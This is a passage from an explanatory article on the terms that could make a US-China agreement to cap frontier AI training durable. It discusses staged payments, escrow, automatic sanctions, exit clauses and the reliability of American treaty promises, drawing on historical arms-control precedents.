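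Governments would also have to learn more about their own developers, or they could sincerely promise compliance and be wrong. No federal law requires American companies to report dangerous capabilities, and the main federal body that tests AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. In China, several agencies split authority over AI companies, and some lack the expertise to test the best models.

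Better inspection would not remove the commitment problem in the two-year example, because the rival already knows exactly what the leader is doing and still cannot make it keep the bargain.

### Terms that might make a bargain last

**Payment in stages** limits what either side can lose at once. A fund could pay a leader every three months while inspectors found that it was keeping to the limit, and stop if the leader left. Each payment would have to be worth more than what the leader could gain by leaving at that point, which would rise as its algorithms improved. A payment that is enough in the first year might be far too small in the fourth. Staged payments are therefore better suited to an agreement whose members expect slow progress than to one they sign just before a breakthrough.

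**A neutral third party** could hold the money. Before Iran released its American hostages in January 1981, the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. The bank released the money once Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left, so neither side had to deliver first and trust the other to follow.

In the two-year example, the leader could deposit a little more than 35, which would go to the rival if the leader paid it only 15 instead of the promised 50. The leader would then lose more by breaking its promise than by keeping it. But a government that expected AI to make it dominant for a century would hardly care about losing a deposit of any realistic size. Finke describes a stronger version, in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development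 by withholding its key. Governments would have to be very sure that nobody could use the keys to shut down a hospital or an air force.

**Automatic sanctions** would spare the parties a debate about whether to punish a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the process. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure meant to avoid such hesitation. After a formal complaint, UN sanctions would return within about a month unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept the result, which made the sanctions less effective.

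A similar rule could restore American chip controls if inspectors caught China training above the limit. It would stop new deliveries but not recover chips China had already received. No equally strong penalty could be restored against the United States. An automatic rule would also make a false alarm more harmful.

**A treaty that takes effect only when named parties join** would not bind one leader while the other waited. Negotiators should keep the list short. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it has not taken effect because it still lacks it from nine, including the United States, China and Russia. Even an AI treaty that named only the two leaders would not slow the race until both joined.

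A baseline date would keep a leader from building extra clusters to be paid for closing them, but it would not keep a fixed training limit from becoming looser after signing. Even if both leaders kept exactly the chips they had on that date, better algorithms could let them train much more capable models within the limit. If the compute needed for a given model halved every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years achieve what had once taken 8 × 10²⁴. The parties would have to let inspectors lower the limit or regularly negotiate a new one.

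**Expiry and exit rules** determine how long a party must wait before it can use an advantage. Finke proposes a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

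The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, after lagging far behind for a long time, gets enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre to house them. No one had built a frontier data centre in less than about four months, so members would have time to respond. Nearly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites had longer notice periods than this one.

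Finke also assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which would make a withdrawal by the United States very different from one by an outsider. Neither leader could lawfully exceed the limit during the four-month notice period. China could use that time to prepare, but it would still start seven months behind, or further if American algorithms had improved more during the pause. If China had used the pause to catch up instead, Washington might want to leave before its lead disappeared. A fixed end date creates a similar problem because, as Finke acknowledges, developers who expected no renewal could spend the last months preparing to race.

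He would leave out the exit clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no such clause, though they can sometimes appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances. Leaving out the clause might make a government hesitate to withdraw, but it would not stop one that thought its survival depended on leaving. It would probably also make both leaders more reluctant to sign.

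### What an American promise is worth

The two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs is hard to win, at least for arms control. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and it last approved a nuclear arms treaty with Russia in 2010. According to Wolfsthal (2020), some analysts thought that legally binding arms control approved by the Senate had no future.

A president has other ways to make an agreement, but each needs a different set of votes or gives the other party less to rely on. Both houses of Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary law, as they did in 1972 with the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. This avoids the two-thirds rule, but 41 senators can usually block a bill. The president can also sign an executive agreement alone. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, and the United States has since left, rejoined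 and left again.

The weakest alternative is a political commitment with no legal force. The 2015 deal with Iran was one, and President Trump abandoned it three years later. Even the AI talks between the United States and China in 2026 began less firmly on the American side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

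Ratification helps, but a future president can still withdraw from a ratified treaty. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. A later Congress can also refuse to fund a promise or pass a law that conflicts with it. Powell mentions "the inability of one Congress to bind another" as a source of commitment problems. In 2023 Congress passed a law to stop a president from leaving NATO without the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, though the courts might not uphold such a law.

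Other countries should therefore value an American promise by what they expect to receive. In the two-year example, the rival needed at least 40 to give up racing, and the leader promised it 50. Suppose the leader is the United States, the payment falls due under the next president, and nothing else guarantees it. If China thinks a ratified treaty has an 80% chance of surviving and an unratified agreement has a 50% chance, the promise is worth 40 with ratification and 25 without. Washington would have to promise 80 to make the unratified agreement worth 40. These percentages are invented, but China would have good reason to ask for more of the payment in advance if the Senate had not voted.

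Political change can also help. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* describes a 2026 book in which Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies. A new president might therefore accept inspections as well as end them. Washington would have to discount China's promises too, because the Chinese leadership does not need an opposition party's votes to ratify a treaty or to leave one.
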